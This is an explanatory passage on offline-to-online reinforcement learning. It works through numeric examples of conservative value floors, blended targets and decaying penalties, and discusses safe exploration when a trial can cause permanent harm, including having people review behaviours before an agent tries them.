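The floor matters when an agent trained offline starts to act. Suppose pessimistic training has left s1 with values of −2 for u, −2.4 for w and −3 for v, and that v is really worth −0.9. If the agent tries v by chance, its value rises to −0.9, well above the −2 for u. The agent then switches from u to v, the worst action available, until it has corrected the other values as well. With a floor at the average return of past behaviour, which is 0.3 if that behaviour chose u and w equally often, the penalty cannot push the value of u below 0.3, so a return of −0.9 does not make the agent prefer v.

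If v is really worth 0.9, the floor helps less. A greedy agent still won't try v, because its untried value of 0.3 is below u's 0.5. But a bonus of just over 0.2 would be enough to make the agent try it, compared with more than 1 under the uncalibrated values.

Song and colleagues use the calibrated critic to choose actions cautiously. A model trained on demonstrations proposes several sequences of actions, the critic scores them, and the robot continues with the highest-scoring one. The critic can choose only among these sequences. They report success rates 4.4% higher than π0, an earlier robot model, on a simulated benchmark, and 12.9% higher on real robots. These figures compare complete systems, so they do not show how much the calibration contributed.

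### Mixing the two estimates

*Seizing Serendipity* (2024) blends values based on recorded actions with ordinary ones. If λ is the weight on the recorded actions, the target for M in the two-state task becomes

$$y_M = 0.9\,\big[\,0.5\,\lambda + 0.9\,(1-\lambda)\,\big]$$

With λ = 0.5, the target is 0.63, which is 0.18 too low if v is worth 0.9. If v is worth −0.9, the agent would do best to take u, and the target is 0.18 too high. SEER's penalty had a similar effect in the discrete example, where M settled at 0.68.

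A blend can also lead the agent back to a successful action that its current policy no longer takes. Suppose the actor now takes w in s1, which yields 0.1, although the buffer contains u, which yields 0.5. The ordinary actor-critic target for M is 0.09. The blended target is 0.27, which makes the agent more likely to return to s1 and relearn u.

However, the blend lowers the value of the route to s1 but leaves the estimate for v at 0.9, so a greedy agent that reaches s1 still takes v.

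### Loosening the restraint

Bai and colleagues say that the conservative estimate approaches the optimal values as the data cover more of the task, so its pull should become less restrictive even if its weight stays the same. But coverage grows only if the agent tries new actions, and a strong pull may prevent that.

Reducing the weight over time eventually lets the agent try v. One simple rule divides the initial weight by the square root of the number of visits to a state, so a weight of 6 falls to 0.6 after 100 visits and to 0.06 after 10,000. But if the agent took u on all 100 visits to s1, those visits provide no information about v. The weight falls anyway, and the agent tries v with no more evidence that it is safe than it had at the start. Counting attempts at each action instead would avoid this, but would keep the restraint on v at full strength until the agent had tried it.

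PBRR reduces its penalties as evidence accumulates. It sets each penalty's weight to 10 divided by the number of comparisons that the hand-written reward ranked correctly, so after 200 such comparisons each weight is 0.05. This lets new comparisons override the starting assumptions. As with visit counts, agreement about familiar runs gives no information about an action that appears in none of them.

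### When one trial can do harm

Optimism is usually worthwhile when the agent can recover from a bad outcome and correct its mistaken guess in the next episode, but when the harm is permanent, trying a bad behaviour even once is a mistake. In the insulin task, for example, the simulated patient can die, after which every reward is zero until the episode ends. Trying every dose that might be best is acceptable in a simulator but not with a real patient.

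Each compromise fails differently in such a task. With a calibrated penalty, the agent usually keeps to known treatments and misses any better one. A blended target may make a dangerous state less attractive, but it does not stop the agent from choosing the dangerous action there. A restraint that fades only postpones the dangerous trial. A bonus for disagreement may steer the agent towards the doses whose effects are least certain.

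Asking people about a behaviour before the agent tries it is safer, but they need something to judge. A simulator or a learned model of the environment can produce a clip of the behaviour, and a doctor may be able to reject a proposed dose just by reading it. Judgements of a simulated clip are only as reliable as the model that produced it, however, and a learned model is likely to be least accurate for actions that no one has tried. Checking first is easier with language models, because a labeller can read an unusual response in a few minutes, before any user sees it. A robot may have to carry out an unusual action, and possibly knock something over, before people can judge the result.
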